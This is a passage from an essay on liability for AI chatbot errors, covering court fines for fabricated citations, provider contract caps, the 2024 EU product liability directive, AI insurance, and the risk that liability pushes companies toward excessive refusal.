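Professionals who pass on a model's errors have paid for them more often than the companies that built the models. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for filing a brief that cited six nonexistent cases from ChatGPT. In September 2025 a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for an opening brief in which 21 of 23 case quotations were fabricated.

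The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions about material invented by AI. It had passed 500 cases by November 2025 and was growing by several a day, so the total is now much higher. Many of the cases involve people who represented themselves, and some judges only issued a warning. Even if each of those 500 cases had led to a $5,000 fine, the fines would have totaled $2.5 million, and developers would have paid none of it.

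Judges have good reason to punish the lawyer, who has a duty to the court and can look up a citation in a minute. The fines affect developers only through lawyers' buying decisions. A lawyer worried about fines may pay for a tool that verifies citations, or may just check them more carefully, which costs the developer nothing. The fines mostly create pressure to prevent citations to cases that don't exist, rather than other errors.

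Australia's employment department paid Deloitte Australia about A$440,000 to review an automated system for penalising welfare recipients. After the report was published in 2025, the academic Christopher Rudge noticed that it cited works that didn't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed the use of an OpenAI model, and agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee.

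The refund covered only part of the fee, but news outlets around the world reported the story, and a consultancy depends heavily on its reputation for careful work. Clients could also see the problem by looking up the references.

### What the contract leaves to the customer

A deployer that has to pay for an error could in principle recover the money from its provider, but the contract usually prevents this. Anthropic's commercial terms of June 2025 are a good example. Three kinds of clause divide the risk:

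- A *disclaimer of warranty* means that the seller makes no promise about quality. Anthropic doesn't promise that outputs are accurate, and it is the customer's job to decide whether they suit its purpose and when a person should review them.
- A *liability cap* sets the most that one side can recover from the other. With some exceptions, it is the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months.
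- An *indemnity* is a promise to deal with somebody else's claim. Anthropic will defend a paying customer against claims that the service or its outputs infringe intellectual property rights, such as copyright. It makes no such promise about outputs that are false.

Suppose a bank pays $200,000 a year for a model, and its chatbot's bad advice leads to $3 million in customer claims. With a cap like this one, the bank could recover at most $200,000 and would have to cover the other $2.8 million itself. It might well recover nothing, because it has to show that the provider broke a promise, and the provider never promised accuracy.

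Customers must also tell their own users to check factual statements before relying on them. A business may therefore display a warning under its chatbot because the provider's contract requires it.

The copyright indemnity shows that providers will accept a legal risk when it helps them sell. They have reasons to treat accuracy differently. A provider knows what it trained the model on, but doesn't know whether a customer will use it to draft birthday cards or to answer questions about insulin. There are also far more false answers than copyright claims. Large customers may be able to negotiate better terms, but small businesses have to accept the standard ones.

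Changing the contract might not make AI models more reliable. In Tsoy's formal model, moving the deployers' existing liability to the provider only raises the provider's fee. This result assumes that deployers already understand the risk and bargain over it, which is doubtful for businesses that don't measure errors.

### The new EU rules on defective products

A manufacturer can't use a contract to avoid the EU's product liability rules. The European Commission's *Liability for defective products* says that the rules date from 1985 and that the EU updated them in 2024. The new law, Directive 2024/2853, covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

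Under the directive, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that the company was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a warning doesn't make an otherwise defective product safe. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or its causal role if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. Walters's claim failed partly because he couldn't say what OpenAI should have done differently, which a claimant under the directive wouldn't have to do.

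However, the directive covers only some kinds of damage. People can claim for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, for damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, and for the loss of private data. They can't claim for damage to their reputation, and companies can't claim at all.

| What follows from a chatbot's error | Does the damage count? |
|---|---|
| A user takes ten times the correct dose and goes to hospital | Yes, including wages lost because of the injury |
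| An agent deletes a family's photographs | Yes |
| A user misses a tax deadline and pays a €2,000 penalty | No, the loss is purely financial |
| A shop orders the wrong stock and loses a customer | No, the loss is financial and the claimant is a business |

The EU law excludes purely financial loss because its purpose is safety, and it leaves other losses to contracts and national law. A faulty toaster can burn only the house it is in, but a false statement about a company's accounts could cost thousands of investors money, and a manufacturer liable for all of those losses would struggle to estimate its exposure. Most everyday AI errors waste time or money without injuring anyone, so the law leaves many of them uncovered.

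Even injuries may not always lead to liability under the directive, because its preamble treats information as not being a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of an Austrian newspaper that had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The court held, under the old directive, that the bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product.

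A chatbot company could make the same argument about a wrong dose. The injured user could reply that the newspaper only printed someone's advice, whereas the chatbot is software that produced the advice itself. The user's argument seems stronger for a product whose main function is answering questions, and it resembles the Munich court's reasoning about AI Overviews. But courts have not yet applied the new directive to a case like this.

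### Should the EU go further?

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI liability directive that would have filled part of the gap by making it easier to prove claims under national fault-based rules, some of which cover financial loss. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive.

The European Parliament argued about AI liability rules on 22 October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal of the directive "a big mistake" and asked for it to be brought back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger, saying everyone would hold the manufacturer liable if it exploded. She wants a liability act that also covers testing and development.

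Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right politician, answered that the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, already gives Europe a full set of rules, parts of which are not yet in force. In her view, companies should learn to comply with the existing rules before anyone adds new ones.

The comparison with the charger works well for injuries, which the product liability directive already covers, but less well for a wrong answer about tax, because nobody expects a charger to be right 98% of the time. The centre-right argument also has a gap, because the Munich court found that the AI Act gave the publishers no claim of their own and only let them complain to a regulator, which doesn't compensate anybody. A company can therefore comply with every rule in the Act and still leave the customer to pay the €2,000 penalty.

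### How insurance could put a price on errors

Insurance could turn occasional large losses into a regular cost that depends on how reliable a model is. Suppose a deployer's chatbot handles a million conversations a year, and ten of them lead to claims that average $5,000. The expected cost is $50,000, and an insurer that adds 40% for expenses and profit would charge $70,000. If a more reliable model caused half as many claims, the premium would fall to $35,000. The deployer would then know, without measuring errors itself, that the better model is worth up to $35,000 more a year.

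To quote those two prices, the insurer needs data on how many claims each kind of product leads to and how much they cost. One year of one customer's claims isn't enough, because a deployer that expects ten claims a year could easily have anywhere from four to seventeen by chance, and the insurer couldn't reliably distinguish it from one that expects five. With a hundred similar deployers, the insurer could clearly tell the difference, since the total would be about 1,000 claims rather than 500.

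Car insurers have decades of such records, but AI insurers have few, and those go out of date quickly. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default models in May, August and October 2026, and many claims take longer to reach an insurer than the few months between these changes. Companies also settle complaints privately and have little reason to tell an insurer about errors that nobody else has noticed.

Errors that affect many customers at once are a bigger problem for insurers. An insurer might cover 10,000 deployers, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss in any year, for an average total of $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, the total will nearly always be between $80 million and $120 million, and the insurer can safely charge a little more than the average. But if all the deployers use the same model and the losses come from a bad update that affects them all, the insurer pays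 nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times in November 2025 that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of simultaneous losses caused by one provider's mistake.

### Exclusions and specialist cover

Many insurers have responded by trying to exclude AI-related claims from their ordinary policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. That cover normally includes defamation, the claim in most of the American lawsuits over false answers. The insurer WR Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for any actual or alleged use of AI. By July, Claims Journal was reporting that insurers were increasingly interested in such exclusions.

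An exclusion has mixed effects on reliability. A large deployer that has to bear its own losses has more reason to choose a dependable model and test it. But a small one may not know that its policy has changed, and if it can't pay a large claim, its victims go uncompensated. It also has less incentive to be careful, because a company with $100,000 in assets can't lose more than that, however much harm it does.

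Some insurers now sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, has covered AI performance since 2018. Armilla, a Canadian company, launched a policy in 2025 with insurers at Lloyd's of London that can pay when a model does worse than expected. For example, Armilla told the Financial Times that the policy could pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which also launched in 2025, combines insurance with its own standard and audits for AI agents.

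These products use tests in place of missing loss data. An insurer that examines a model before covering it can set a price without waiting years for claims. The deployer also gets an independent opinion from the insurer, which has a stronger reason to be honest than most testers because it will lose money if its opinion is wrong. But a policy like Armilla's compares a model with its own expected performance. A chatbot that has always been right 85% of the time wouldn't trigger a payment, so the incentive to raise its accuracy has to come from the premium.

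Insurance for deployers also affects the provider only indirectly. An insurer that pays a claim can often try to recover the money from whoever caused the loss, but it takes over only the deployer's rights. If the contract caps the provider's liability at a year's fees, the insurer faces the same cap. Beyond that, the insurer can put pressure on providers only by charging deployers higher premiums for some models than for others, publicly enough that deployers switch.

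### More caution instead of better answers?

Liability may make companies more cautious without making their models more accurate. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) suggests that Google could remove AI Overviews in Germany if higher courts uphold the Munich ruling. Chatbot companies can't do the same, because generated answers are their whole product, so some might leave the country. The article also quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier, who expects that liability could make many current uses of AI agents commercially unviable. Grünecker worries about overly restrictive moderation.

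A service that can't afford to pay for the harm it does shouldn't be on the market if the company collects most of the benefit the service creates, but companies that offer free chatbots don't. Suppose a right answer is worth $1 to the user and a wrong one does $10 of harm. The user gains on average from any answer with less than a 9% chance of being wrong. If the company earns 2 cents per answer and pays for all the harm, it will answer only when that chance is below 0.2%. It would refuse a question it had a 99% chance of answering correctly, although the answer would be worth 89 cents to the user on average.

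A company with no liability has the opposite problem, because it earns its 2 cents even when the answer is probably wrong. Some liability would help, but full liability would go too far unless the company could charge more for answers it guarantees.

Disclaimers are the cheapest response, and how common they become depends on the courts. In Walters, the court counted warnings to users in the developer's favor. Goldman points out that if such warnings were enough to defeat a claim, lawsuits of this kind would be pointless. The Munich court did not excuse Google because of what users supposedly know, and under the EU directive a warning doesn't excuse an unsafe product. A company that operates in both the United States and Europe can add warnings everywhere, but in Europe it will also need to address errors in the answers themselves.

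The outcome for the Munich publisher is mildly encouraging. By the time of the judgment, Google's overviews for the same search no longer repeated the accusations. They told readers not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company mentioned in a similar context, which is more useful than refusing to answer. But Google attributed the change to revision through machine learning, so the complaint may not have caused it, and Keene says that false statements about him continued for more than a year.

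A duty to check after a complaint, as the Munich court considered, would give companies less reason to refuse to answer questions than liability for every error. A company would have to pay only if it ignored a warning about a specific mistake. But people harmed before the first complaint would get nothing, and the duty would never apply to errors that nobody reports.
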